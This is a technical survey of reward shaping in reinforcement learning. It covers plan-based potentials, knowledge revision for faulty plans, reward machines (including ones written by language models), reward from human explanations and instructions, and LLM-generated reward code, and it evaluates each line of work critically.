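Few designers can estimate the value of every state, but many can describe a task's actions in a domain theory. Goal regression uses such a theory to generalise a success the agent has already had. *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ and Kudenko, 2008) uses one before the agent has succeeded. A planner finds a route to the goal, and the potential rises as the agent completes the steps of the plan.

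### From a plan to a potential

The designer writes the actions in STRIPS, a standard planning notation. In the locked-door task, "unlock" has the preconditions "agent at the door" and "key in hand", and the effect "door open". From the actions, the starting facts and the goal, a planner computes the same five-action plan as before. The plan passes through six abstract states, numbered 0 to 5, each of which covers many concrete states. A concrete state's potential is the number of the abstract state it matches.

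Later papers by Kudenko's group multiply that number by the largest available reward divided by the number of steps, so each step here is worth 0.2. They also set the potential of terminal states to zero, which the invariance guarantee requires. With γ at 0.9, the agent receives these rewards:

| Action | Potential afterwards | Shaping reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the key | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
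| Pick up the key | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Walk to the door | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Unlock | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Step through | 0 (terminal) | −0.8 | 0.2 |

The discounted shaping rewards sum to zero, so the plan is still worth 0.656 from the start, but the agent now gets a reward for its first useful action. Without the scaling, the potential in front of the open door would be 4, and stepping through (the last row) would earn 1 − 4 = −3. This step would still be optimal, but an untrained agent would at first learn to avoid it.

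The designer also has to choose a potential for states outside the plan. Suppose the key in the plan is the wrong one and the right key is elsewhere in the room. The agent reaches the door, cannot unlock it and has to leave the plan. If off-plan states have a potential of zero, its first move away from the door brings a shaping penalty of 0.6. Grześ and Kudenko instead give an off-plan state the potential of the last plan step the agent reached, which reduces the penalty to 0.06. The potential then depends on the agent's history, so this is a case of dynamic potential-based shaping.

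### Six flags in a maze

Grześ and Kudenko tested the method in a maze of 13 by 18 squares, divided into five rooms and two halls, with six flags to collect. The agent receives a reward only when it reaches the goal square, which ends the episode. The reward is proportional to the number of flags it carries. Because the goal is close to the start, an agent easily learns to go there before collecting all the flags. The best plan has 16 high-level actions.

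They compared five versions of SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, over ten runs each. Without shaping, the agent never learned to bring more than one flag. Only two versions learned to collect all six, and not in every run. One used the plan's potential, and the other added the number of flags collected to that potential. With the obvious hand-made potential, which counts only the flags collected, the agent never learned to collect all six.

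The fifth version used an abstract decision process, a small model in which each state combines the agent's room with the flags it holds. Value iteration solved this model, and the resulting values served as potentials. The designer supplied the same knowledge as for the plan, but the solution covered all 448 abstract states instead of one path. This version still did worse than the less informed ones.

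Grześ and Kudenko attribute the failure to the number of attractive routes. A plan raises the potential along one path, so the agent repeats that path and soon learns its value, whereas the abstract process raises the potential along many paths and the agent tries them all. The short trip with one flag then looks best before the agent has learned the value of any long route. In the first 50 episodes of one run, the agent visited 202 abstract states with the abstract process's potentials and 106 with the plan. A count from a single run is weak evidence, but the result is a useful warning that potentials closer to the true values can still make the agent learn more slowly if they spread its exploration too widely.

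The choice mattered much less for DynaQ, which learns a model of the environment and practises on simulated experience. It collected an average of 5.4 of the six flags without shaping, and all six in all ten runs with the plan.

### When the plan is wrong

Grześ and Kudenko then introduced four kinds of error.

| Error in the plan | Result |
|---|---|
| Overlooks a door between two rooms | Little harm, because using the door raises the potential by three steps at once |
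| Assumes a door that does not exist | SARSA fails, but DynaQ gets close to the optimum |
| Omits one flag | Only DynaQ with the plan's potential does better than the faulty plan |
| Collects the flags in an inefficient order | Only DynaQ with the plan and flag count combined does better than the faulty plan |

None of these errors changes the optimal policy. The agents just did not find it in the time they had.

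Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko cite this study in *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping* as evidence that a partly wrong plan can be worse than none. Grześ and Kudenko themselves, however, concluded that agents with faulty plans still did best with plan-based shaping. The missing-door results fit the more negative reading, at least for SARSA.

A small error can disable most of a plan. In one example from Efthymiadis and colleagues, the maze contains only flag A, but the designer believes there is also a flag C. The third of the plan's nine steps is to pick up flag C, and every later step includes the fact "flag C taken", which never becomes true. The agent can therefore never match a step beyond the second and gets no credit for finding flag A.

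Their remedy, knowledge revision, lets the agent correct the facts behind the plan:

1. After each episode, the program computes a confidence value for every flag in the plan, the ratio of episodes in which the agent found it to episodes in which it did not.
2. If the value is below 0.3, the program marks the flag for checking.
3. When the agent next enters the room where that flag should be, it stops learning and searches the room, trying every action once in every square.
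4. If the agent finds the flag, the program resets the confidence value. Otherwise it deletes the flag from its list of facts, and the planner computes a new plan.

The search is necessary because low confidence can mean either that the flag does not exist or that the agent has not yet learned to reach it. In the example, the search removes flag C and the plan shrinks to four steps.

Efthymiadis and colleagues gave agents plans with one, two or three non-existent flags and ran each condition ten times for 50,000 episodes. Agents without revision performed below the optimum throughout. Agents with revision matched those with a correct plan after a few hundred episodes, and results were similar with up to eight false flags. Every agent had a plan, so the comparison does not show how long an agent without one would have taken.

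The opposite error, leaving a real flag off the list, is easier to correct because the agent can discover the flag by picking it up. In *Overcoming Erroneous Domain Knowledge in Plan-Based Reward Shaping*, Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2013) added each newly found flag to the list and replanned. Performance again came close to that of a correct plan within a few hundred episodes.

The search needs a simulator because the agent jumps back to squares with untried actions instead of walking there. It also requires each action to always have the same result, because otherwise one try would prove nothing. *Knowledge-Based Reward Shaping with Knowledge Revision in Reinforcement Learning* (Efthymiadis, 2014) relaxed the second requirement by revising an abstract decision process instead of a plan. Experience then adjusts the probability of each transition, so no fact has to be either true or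 false. The thesis also tested plan revision in the strategy game StarCraft, with missing facts, false facts and both together.

### Long plans and skipped steps

Müller, Berg and Kudenko (2023), in *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning*, left the faulty plan as it was and changed the potential. They found that a potential that rises by the same amount at each step becomes discouraging late in a long plan. Measured in steps, moving from step k to step k + 1 earns

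γ(k + 1) − k = γ − (1 − γ)k

which shrinks as k grows. Meanwhile, each move without progress costs (1 − γ) times the current potential, and that cost increases. With γ at 0.99, an agent that has just advanced from step 1 to step 2 can make about 68 more moves before the penalties outweigh the reward. After advancing from step 10 to step 11, it can make only about 8. An agent that needs 30 moves to reach the next subgoal would do better, in the short run, not to have advanced at all.

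Müller and colleagues therefore let the potential grow by a constant factor b:

Φ(s) = R_G × b^step(s) / b^|P|

where R_G is the reward at the goal and |P| is the number of steps in the plan. The agent then has the same number of moves after every step, about 344 with their choice of b = 32. The factor must exceed 1/γ, or advancing earns nothing. In their tests, agents failed whenever b was below that limit, and the exact value above it made little difference.

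Müller and colleagues used tabular Q-learning, with ten runs per condition and 500,000 steps of training. In a household task, a robot had to open two locked doors with the right keys, recharge and reach the goal. The plan did not specify which key to pick up. By the end of training, agents with either kind of plan potential solved the task reliably, while unaided agents did so in 40% of runs. The researchers then added ten useless steps to the start of the plan, leading to a key that opened nothing. With this plan, agents with the evenly rising potential never succeeded, while those with the exponential potential did best of all the methods.

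The hardest test was a crafting game based on Minecraft. The plan told the agent to collect four pieces of wood before making anything, but the agent could carry only one. With the exponential potential, all ten runs solved the task reliably after 150,000 steps. These agents learned to skip the impossible steps and collect more wood when they needed it. With the evenly rising potential, only one run succeeded, and it did so late and unreliably. Unaided agents never succeeded, and neither did a rival method that learned a separate policy for each subgoal, because it needs a plan that works in at least one order.

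The exponential form gives the early steps of a long plan very small potentials. In a plan of 20 steps with b = 32, the potential of the first step is less than 10⁻²⁸ of the goal reward. A table of values can rank numbers that small, but a neural network would probably treat them as zero. A smaller b would help but would allow fewer moves per step. Müller and colleagues did not compare their method with knowledge revision, so it is unclear when a designer should repair a plan and when the agent can be left to work around it.

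### Plans for several agents

With several agents, even correct plans can conflict. In *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Devlin and Kudenko put two agents in the flag maze and rewarded both for the total number of flags. When a central planner divided the flags between them, they consistently collected all six. When each agent had its own plan to collect everything, one typically walked straight to the goal and left the other to collect the flags. Agents with these individual plans still did better than agents without shaping, but took longer than the coordinated pair.

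Starting with very high value estimates encourages exploration, and this narrowed the gap. With twelve flags, however, it made learning so slow that Devlin and Kudenko completed only one run. Efthymiadis's thesis reports that potentials from an abstract decision process helped agents resolve such conflicts without sharing information. The many rewarded routes that had distracted a single agent may help here, because an agent that finds a flag gone can follow another route.

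### Reward machines

A plan describes one route to the goal, whereas a reward machine can describe several. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) define a reward machine in *Reward Machines* as a finite automaton that tracks progress through a task. It has a starting state, other states and usually some terminal ones. After each move, a labelling function identifies which relevant facts are true, such as "the agent is at the office". Those facts and the current machine state determine the next machine state and the reward.

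In their main example, an agent must bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the agent gets coffee. From u₁, reaching the office earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Breaking a decoration ends the episode with no reward. The policy takes both the agent's position and the machine state as inputs, because the position alone does not show whether the agent has the coffee. Machines can express sequences, loops and alternatives, but not unlimited counting.

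Unlike a plan, a reward machine defines the native reward. If the machine is wrong, the agent learns the wrong task, and no choice of potential can prevent that.

If the machine is right, its structure supplies a potential automatically. Toro Icarte and colleagues, who had introduced this method with Alberto Camacho in 2019, treat each transition of the machine as a single action and run value iteration on the machine alone:

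v(u) = max [ r + γ v(u′) ]

where the maximum is over the transitions out of u. With γ at 0.9, v is 1 after the agent gets the coffee and 0.9 before. They then set the potential to −v(u). The minus sign is surprising, since the ideal potential is V* itself. The table compares the two choices.

| Event | Shaping reward with Φ = −v | Shaping reward with Φ = v |
|---|---|---|
| A move without progress, before coffee | 0.09 | −0.09 |
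| Getting the coffee | 0 | 0 |
| A move without progress, after coffee | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Delivering the coffee | 1 | −1 |
| Breaking a decoration before coffee | 0.9 | −0.9 |

With the minus sign, the agent earns slightly more per move once it has the coffee, as Toro Icarte and colleagues intended. But they acknowledge that it also earns 0.9 for breaking a decoration. The same side effect led untrained agents into the lava when their potentials were negative.

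In two grid worlds, shaping improved both ordinary Q-learning and CRM, a method that learns from each move as if the machine had been in every one of its states. The learners started with value estimates of 2, although no policy in the coffee task can earn more than 1. By Wiewiora's equivalence, shaping with −v has the same effect as lowering those estimates to 1.1 before coffee and 1.0 after. Part of the improvement may therefore come from less exaggerated starting values rather than from guidance towards the goal.

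The same shaping, however, slowed a hierarchical method in the grid worlds, and Toro Icarte and colleagues could not identify why. In a task with continuous movement, where agents had to touch coloured balls in a given order, it lowered the performance of every method when one network learned ten tasks at once. The researchers concluded that shaping helped in discrete domains but not in continuous ones.

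Using the reward machine for CRM helped more than using it for shaping, and CRM beat the standard learner in every experiment. In one, a simulated running robot had to go back and forth between two points. With CRM it averaged nine laps per episode, while the standard learner was no better than random after 30 million steps.

### Machines written by language models

Someone still has to write the machine and its labelling function. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to write both. The model took a description and an image of the task and produced the automaton, Python code for the labels and a short instruction for each machine state. A second model criticised the draft, and a person could correct it. The agent received the current state's instruction as an extra input, so it could reuse what it had learned about an instruction such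 as "pick up a blue key" in other tasks.

They tested this on several grid tasks with keys and doors. In the three hardest, agents with the generated machines earned nearly the maximum reward, while none of the baselines made progress. In a three-dimensional world like Minecraft, an agent with a machine learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. The same learner without a machine made almost no progress.

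The differences are large, but each result averages only three runs. The baselines also had no list of subgoals to learn from, so the comparison reflects the value of the subgoals more than the quality of the model's machines. A comparison with hand-written machines would have separated the two effects.

ARM-FM adds the machine's rewards directly to the native reward, rather than as differences in a potential. Creus Castanyer and colleagues prove that a well-designed machine preserves the optimal policy, but this guarantee depends on the design. A machine that gives too much reward for picking up the key could still make the agent take a useless detour to fetch it when the door is already open.

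Creus Castanyer and colleagues asked several open models to write machines for 1,000 grid tasks and had another language model judge the results. Larger models wrote correct machines much more often. More recently, *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) tested Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, by having it write ten machines for each of twelve tasks and comparing them with expert-written ones. In 114 of 120 cases, Gemma's machine gave the same results as the expert's on every possible sequence of events. Gemma's other six machines were malformed, which a program can detect before training starts. When Gemma received the experts' list of relevant facts, all 120 machines were correct.

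The labels were a bigger problem. Parac and Ardon had Gemma decide from images which facts were true, and a single false label can move the machine to the wrong state, so they kept a probability for each state instead of committing to one. They also built physical preconditions into the machine. For example, a drawer cannot count as open before the agent has unlocked it.

To isolate the effect of the labels, they trained the policies with the expert-written machines. In a simulated task of opening a drawer and a window, the success rate was 59% when the program treated every label as correct and 98% when it used the probabilities and preconditions. When the robot had to close and lock them, the rates were 16% and 53%, compared with 97% for perfect labels. Gemma was least reliable at recognising that a drawer or window was closed.

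Parac and Ardon also computed potentials by value iteration on the machine, without the minus sign. In a grid world with accurate labels, the agent learned faster with these potentials than with the machine's rewards alone. They then added Gemma's estimates of how close the agent was to its next subgoal. The estimates sometimes sped up early learning further, but in one task their noise lowered the final success rate. In two others they did not help, because the rule for combining estimates for several conditions made the agent seem closer to the subgoal than it was.

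## Explanations and advice from people

Writing a plan or a reward machine requires knowing a formal notation. Most people who understand a task would rather explain it in words, for example by saying that a move is good because it stops the opponent from winning. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, describe five steps by which such advice changes an agent's behaviour. The system receives the advice, converts it into an internal representation, puts that into a form the learner can use, combines it with what the agent has already learned, and judges the quality of the advice. Hu and colleagues' learned weights are one way to judge that quality. The methods below focus on the second and third steps, which turn a sentence or a mark on a picture into something a learning algorithm can process.

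### From an instruction to a potential

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a character climbs ladders and dodges skulls to collect keys, is a standard test for sparse rewards. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an ordinary learner played for 72 hours, saw more than 200 million frames and still scored 0. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, took 15 short tasks from the game. In each, the agent had to get from a fixed start to a fixed goal, with a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before it. A person supplied one sentence of help, such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left". Their system, LEARN, turns the sentence into a shaping reward in four steps:

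1. Paid online workers watched three-second clips of people playing and wrote what they would tell a friend to do to play the same way. The researchers discarded useless answers such as "Good game!" and kept 6,870 descriptions.
2. For each stretch of play, a program computes how often the player used each of the game's 18 actions.
3. A neural network learns, from matching and mismatched pairs, to estimate the probability p that a description fits a set of action frequencies.
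4. While the agent trains, the program updates its action frequencies after every move. The potential is p − (1 − p), and the agent receives the usual potential-based reward.

If the instruction is to go left and one more step left raises p from 0.5 to 0.6, the potential rises from 0 to 0.2. With γ = 0.99, the agent receives a shaping reward of 0.198.

This potential depends on the agent's past actions and not on its current state, so the 1999 theorem does not apply directly. Goyal and colleagues make it apply by adding the action counts to the state. Grześ showed that the potential must be zero at the end of an episode, but their proof does not address this requirement. Before scaling, the potential can be as high as 1, which equals the reward for reaching the goal, so a nonzero potential at the end could change which policy is optimal.

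Over 500,000 training steps on each task, PPO agents with the language reward completed 1,529 episodes on average, compared with 903 for agents without it. Learning was significantly faster on 11 of the 15 tasks, slower on one and no different on three. These task counts are a better guide than the average, because the tasks differed so much in difficulty that the easy ones dominate it. The final policies were significantly better on eight tasks and significantly worse on none.

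The wording of the descriptions affected how well the agent learned. For one task, two workers wrote that the agent should go left and then down the ladder, while a third mentioned only going left under the skulls. With the third description, the language reward fell as the agent moved down more often, and learning was not significantly faster than without the language reward. On the task where language slowed learning, one description was "Jump once then down". The reward rose when the agent went left (a correlation of 0.51) and was almost unrelated to jumping on the spot (0.07). Goyal and colleagues suggest that the network never learned the word "jump" properly, because players usually jump while moving sideways and people use the same word for both kinds of jump.

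These cases are the best evidence that the content of the sentence matters. A run with a description of a different task would have been a stronger test, since any reward that makes an agent favour a few actions may also help it. LEARN also ignores the order of actions and the objects on the screen, so an agent that jumps in the wrong place gets the same reward as one that clears the skull. Cao, Ramachandra and Yu (2023) extended the system in *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, and their agents completed 15 tasks in the game more often on average than agents using LEARN.

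### From a reason to a reward

"Jump over the skull" is an instruction and gives no reason. Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, attach rewards to reasons instead. Their explanations are sentences that name one or more concepts, and a concept has to meet three conditions:

- It must come from human knowledge of the task. In chess, "capturing a queen" qualifies, but "higher Q-value" does not.
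- It must bear on the goal. "King safety" qualifies. "Knight in A4" does not, because on its own it has no connection with winning.
- It must cover many situations. "Checkmate" qualifies, but a list of every piece's square does not.

Goal regression meets the last two conditions automatically, but in Das and colleagues' method a person has to find suitable concepts. Some good moves have no suitable concept, such as a pawn move that makes a capture possible two turns later. Das and colleagues leave these cases to future work, so their method adds no reward for the moves whose benefit is most delayed.

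The experiments tested the method on Connect 4, in which two players drop tokens into columns and try to line up four, and on Lunar Lander, in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. Connect 4 has five concepts and a neutral label, which combine into nine possible explanations, such as "Play column 6 because it blocks the opponent from a win".

The system has to match moves with explanations, and it does so with a joint embedding, a pair of networks whose outputs can be compared directly. One network reads the board before and after the move and produces a vector of 16 numbers. The other reads the sentence and produces a vector of the same length. For each pair, training reduces

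(‖state vector − sentence vector‖ − y)²

where y is 0 if the sentence fits the move and 1 if it does not. After perfect training, every move would be at distance 0 from its correct explanation and at distance 1 from the others. The Connect 4 networks learned from about 328,000 moves by an expert policy, each paired with its correct explanation and all eight wrong ones.

When a new agent makes a move during its own training, the system computes the move's vector and retrieves the explanation with the nearest sentence vector. It then looks up the reward for the concepts in that explanation:

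| Concept | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wins the game | 10 |
| Blocks an opponent's win | 5 |
| Makes three in a row | 1 |
| Takes the centre | 1 |
| Makes three in a row that the opponent has blocked | 0 |
| None | 0 |

The explanation therefore determines when the agent gets a reward, but not its size. Das and colleagues chose the reward amounts for Connect 4 by trying many combinations, and took those for Lunar Lander from a reward that experts had already written. The Connect 4 rewards are plain bonuses rather than differences in a potential. If an agent can win at once but makes another three in a row first, it gets 11 instead of 10 under the table's rewards, before discounting. The game's finite length limits the harm, but the optimal policy may still change.

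The learner was MuZero, an algorithm that learns a model of the game and uses it to plan. According to the paper's text, MuZero with shaping reached the same win rate in Connect 4 with about 200,000 fewer training samples than without it. In the figure caption, the reduction is about 200 training steps. Das and colleagues mention training runs of around 400,000 steps, so a reduction of 200 would be negligible. A factor of a thousand may be missing from the caption, but the paper does not resolve the discrepancy.

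The system retrieved the wrong explanation for 13.9% of moves during training. It had the most trouble with blocked wins and blocked rows. Agents still learned about as fast as those whose rewards came from exact rules, so these errors did little harm in this game.

That comparison also weakens the case for the method. Das and colleagues used a program to label the positions, so the exact rules existed from the start, and the same program could have given out the rewards directly, without any errors. An embedding would be more useful for concepts that people recognise but cannot write as a rule. Das and colleagues suggest collecting explanations from commentators or from players thinking aloud, but did not try it. The reported saving also does not account for obtaining an expert policy to supply the positions.

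In Lunar Lander, retrieval was almost perfect, and agents matched the performance of those trained with the experts' reward. This was nearly inevitable, since both the concepts and the amounts came from that reward. The experiment shows that the system can reproduce a known reward from explanations. It had no condition without shaping, so it does not measure how much the reward helped.

The wording of the sentences does not affect the reward. Each combination of concepts has one fixed sentence, so a network that picked one of nine numbered labels would serve the agent equally well. But the sentences did help people. In a study with 75 Connect 4 novices, those who read the retrieved explanations while watching an expert play improved more than those who saw only the moves, as measured by average shaped reward per move rather than games won. In a Lunar Lander study with 105 participants, the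 full explanations did not help, but a version that kept only the most urgent concepts and grouped repeated ones did.

### Explanations that add no reward

An agent that receives rewards for explained moves gets more feedback as well as better reasons. An experiment must keep the feedback and remove the reasons to separate their effects. Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) did this in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* with EXPAND, a method in which the explanations are marks on a picture.

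A trainer watches a replay of the agent's play, labels actions as good or bad, and marks the parts of the screen that matter for the decision. In the driving game Enduro, these might be the lanes and the cars ahead. A program then makes several copies of the frame with everything else blurred. Each copy keeps the original's label, and the learner is penalized if its value estimates for a copy differ from those for the original. The labels leave the environment's reward unchanged and act directly on the value estimates, making a good action's estimate the highest and pushing a bad action's below that of the best alternative by a fixed margin. Unlike potential-based shaping, this method doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy is preserved, so the agent depends on the trainer being right.

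Guan and colleagues compared EXPAND with four alternatives that received the same good and bad labels. They used five tasks: a taxi game on a grid, Pong, Asterix, Enduro and the first room of Montezuma's Revenge.

| Alternative | Result |
|---|---|
| Labels with no marks | Learned more slowly than EXPAND in four tasks and equally well in Montezuma's Revenge |
| Labels, with blurring or cropping that ignores the marks | No better than labels alone, and worse in some tasks |
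| Labels, with a second network that predicts the marks and hides the rest of the screen | Better than labels alone only in Pong |
| Labels, with a penalty when the network's attention differs from the marks | No usable policy in any task |

The first two rows indicate that the content of the explanation helped, since neither the labels nor the additional images account for the gain. In the taxi game and Pong, the learner needed about 35% less experience and 35% fewer labels. The methods in the last two rows used the same marks but got little benefit from them, so even a correct explanation is of little value if the learner uses it in the wrong way.

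Most of these labels and marks came from programs, which don't tire and are more consistent than people. Guan and colleagues also ran Enduro with human trainers, three times per method. In 30 minutes, the trainers gave an average of 2,405 labels without marks or 2,026 with them, and agents learned significantly better with the marks, despite having fewer labels. Marking took little time because software outlined the cars and lanes, and trainers only had to remove the irrelevant outlines.

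Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, trained an agent to predict explanatory sentences. The agent enters a room with four objects and is rewarded for choosing the odd one out, such as the only green one. The objects' other features come in matching pairs, so the agent has to compare all four. The environment supplies a sentence about an object's relevant properties when the agent faces it, and another after the choice about why it was right or wrong. An extra output of the network learns to predict these sentences, and the prediction errors adjust the same internal representation that the policy uses. The agent doesn't need the sentences after training.

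In a two-dimensional version, agents that predicted explanations chose correctly 91.3% of the time, compared with 61.9% for agents that did not. In a three-dimensional version, agents that predicted explanations chose correctly 92.7% of the time, while the others did so 29.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether any extra prediction task would have been enough. Random sentences unrelated to the room gave no benefit. Sentences that matched the room but not the agent's behaviour led to much slower learning, and to no learning in a harder set of tasks. Reconstructing the whole image, which involves far more information than a sentence, was not enough either. Giving the agent the explanations as an input also failed to help, perhaps because an input is easier to ignore than a prediction target. The gain therefore came from explanations tied to what the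 agent had just done.

In another of their experiments, explanations determined which of three equally rewarded rules agents learned. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so an agent could earn full reward by attending to any of the three, whatever the explanations mentioned. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations chose by colour 55% of the time. Agents whose explanations mentioned only shape chose by shape 87.5% of the time, and those with texture explanations chose by texture 86.2% of the time.

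A program wrote all these sentences at exactly the right moments. The agents knew no language at the start and needed to see similar sentences many times, which would be a lot of work for a human teacher. The agents did not need explanations in easier tasks, where only colour and position mattered.

Explanations helped only a little in a pilot study by Tulli, Wallkötter and colleagues (2020), *Learning from Explanations and Demonstrations*, in which one agent taught another a two-player arithmetic game. Each explanation gave the reward for the teacher's move and how much more or less some other moves would have earned. All learners saw 100,000 examples, whether from their own play, demonstrations or explanations. Those with explanations needed slightly fewer examples to win most of their games, but adding demonstrations brought no further improvement, and Tulli and colleagues concluded that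 the data did not confirm the benefit they had expected. The learner treated each explanation as one more experience for Q-learning, so explanations could add little when the number of examples was held equal. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that these explanations failed because they were not connected to the task's abstract structure.

### Asking people to write the code

People can also put their knowledge into the learner themselves, if they can program. Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, studied how well this works with 51 people. Three were experts and 48 were computer science students who knew only the basics of reinforcement learning. The study compared three techniques. One was a shaping reward. Another was abstraction, in which the designer merges states so that they share one value. The third, which the researchers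 had devised, was a similarity function σ, a number between 0 and 1 for how alike two state-action pairs are. After each step, the learner updates every pair that resembles the one it has just experienced:

Q(s̃, ã) ← Q(s̃, ã) + α σ(s, a, s̃, ã) δ

where δ is the usual Q-learning error and α is the learning rate. In a soccer game, for example, a designer might declare each position similar to its mirror image. Like a region in explanation-based learning, a similarity function spreads one experience over many states, but it relies on the designer's judgement instead of a domain theory.

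Each student had 45 minutes per technique and had to beat ordinary Q-learning, either on average during training or at the end. The table shows how many of the 16 students in each task succeeded.

| Task | Shaping reward | Similarities | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer on a small grid | supplied to everyone | 12 | 3 |
| Pursuit, in which two predators chase a prey | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| Super Mario | 5 | 3 | 6 |

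In Pursuit, shaping was the most effective single technique. During training, predators needed an average of 45 steps to catch the prey with shaping, 110 with similarities, 132 with abstraction and 144 with no help. Fourteen of the 16 students chose to reward moves towards the prey and discourage all others. Combining each student's shaping reward with the same student's similarities reduced the average to 37 steps, but performance at the end of training was slightly worse than with shaping alone.

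The few Pursuit agents that failed scored between 4 and 120 times worse than plain Q-learning. In soccer, faulty similarities did much less harm. Agents that used them won 57% of their games during training, compared with 61% for Q-learning.

Most students made learning worse in Super Mario, whichever technique they used. The obvious shaping reward, for moving right towards the princess, works poorly because Mario must also avoid enemies and gaps. Rosenfeld and colleagues mainly blame the time limit, since each test run took up to half a minute. The students rated similarities the most suitable technique for Mario and the least frustrating, yet 13 of the 16 failed with it.

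Students also found shaping the least mentally demanding technique in Pursuit. On a standard workload questionnaire, they scored its mental demand at 44, compared with 60 for abstraction and 71 for similarities. Rosenfeld and colleagues measured how agents performed within a fixed amount of training and did not compute the optimal policies. Some of the successful rewards may therefore have made a worse policy optimal, as many designers' rewards did in Booth and colleagues' study, even though Rosenfeld and colleagues' results look more encouraging.

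The three experts worked without a time limit, each on a different task. They took about half an hour per technique for soccer, three hours for Pursuit and two to two and a half hours for Mario. All their shaping rewards sped up learning, but the extra hours helped little. The Pursuit expert tried about a dozen shaping functions and found the first was best. The Mario expert's shaping functions got worse the longer the expert worked on them, whereas adding more similarities kept improving the results.

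The Pursuit expert's reward was 10⁻²² for a move towards the prey and −10⁻²² for any other move. A difference that small is enough to rank moves in a table, but once the predators first catch the prey, the advice has almost no influence because the native reward of 1 is so much larger.

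## Language and vision models as sources of shaping rewards

Shaping rewards are slow to write by hand and easy to get wrong, even for small grids. A pretrained language model has been trained on a lot of text about keys, doors and drawers, so it might supply the domain explanation instead. Researchers have used this knowledge to reward a separate agent in two ways. The model either writes the reward as a program, which then runs without the model, or evaluates states the agent has reached, and these evaluations are turned into a potential.

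### Letting the model write the reward

Two systems published in 2024 established the common approach to generating reward code. Text2Reward, by Xie and colleagues, gives a language model a task description and a compact summary of the environment, and the model returns a program that computes a reward at every step. Eureka, by Ma and colleagues, has GPT-4 write such programs and runs an evolutionary search over hundreds of them in parallel simulations. Neither system provides much insight into why a generated reward fails.

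*When LLM Reward Design Fails*, by Wang and colleagues, treats a bad reward as a bug to diagnose. Its main tests use PPO agents in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with sparse rewards. One of them, DoorKey-8×8, is the locked-door task on an 8 by 8 grid. The model is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It writes a function that reads each move, including facts such as the agent's position and what it is carrying, and returns the shaped reward. The function also has a memory that lasts for one episode, so it can pay a bonus once and not again. The procedure has five steps:

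1. A program checks that the function runs without errors.
2. In a probe run, an agent trains with the function for 500 episodes.
3. If the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, the function is accepted. If not, simple rules look for known faults. A mean reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% suggests that the agent is collecting bonuses without finishing. If both figures are below 0.1, the bonuses may be too small.
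4. The model receives its own code, the probe results, the diagnosis and a fixed list of common mistakes, and writes a new version.
5. After at most three rounds, a fresh agent trains for 3,000 episodes with the latest version.

In one run on DoorKey-8×8, the first draft of the shaping reward gave the agent 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. Holding the key for 45 steps therefore earned as much as picking it up and opening the door combined. The agent's success rate in the probe was 29%. The first revision removed the reward for holding the key and added one for getting further to the right, which raised the rate to 67%. The next revision reached 78%. The final version kept the one-time bonuses and added a small penalty for standing still too long, and the fully trained agent succeeded 99% of the time.

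Wang and colleagues call the fault in that first draft reward flooding, because small rewards on every step outweigh the reward for finishing. In a worse case, the reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles, like Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle, and solved the task about 5% of the time. The other common fault was misreading the environment's interface, for example by treating the action number for "turn left" as a direction of travel.

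The table gives success rates over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over 10 seeds. "One-shot" means the model's first draft, with no revision.

| Task | No shaping | One-shot code | Revised code | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
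| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In the last two tasks, agents did best without shaping. Both are mainly navigation tasks, one past lava and the other between rooms, and agents without shaping already succeed fairly often. One-shot code fairly clearly reduced performance, by about three standard errors in each task. Revised code also did worse than no shaping, but the difference could be due to chance. In two harder tasks, BlockedUnlockPickup and MultiRoom-N6, success rates stayed below 1% with every kind of reward, so better reward code is not always enough.

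### What the controls leave of the gain

The revised code was allowed more training episodes, up to 4,500 including the probes. Unaided agents barely improved when given 4,500 episodes, reaching 4.7% on DoorKey-8×8 and 12.9% on KeyCorridor. One-shot code stayed at 58% on DoorKey-8×8 but rose from 31% to 55% on KeyCorridor, so training time explains part of the gap there.

A second set of controls varied what the model received when it revised its code.

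| Input to the revision | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Probe results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Probe results and the list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Probe results, the list and the diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Asking the model to try again with only the numbers improved results on KeyCorridor little or not at all. Adding the fixed list recovered 59 of the 75 points between the first and last rows. The diagnosis added another 10 points on one task and 16 on the other, but neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero.

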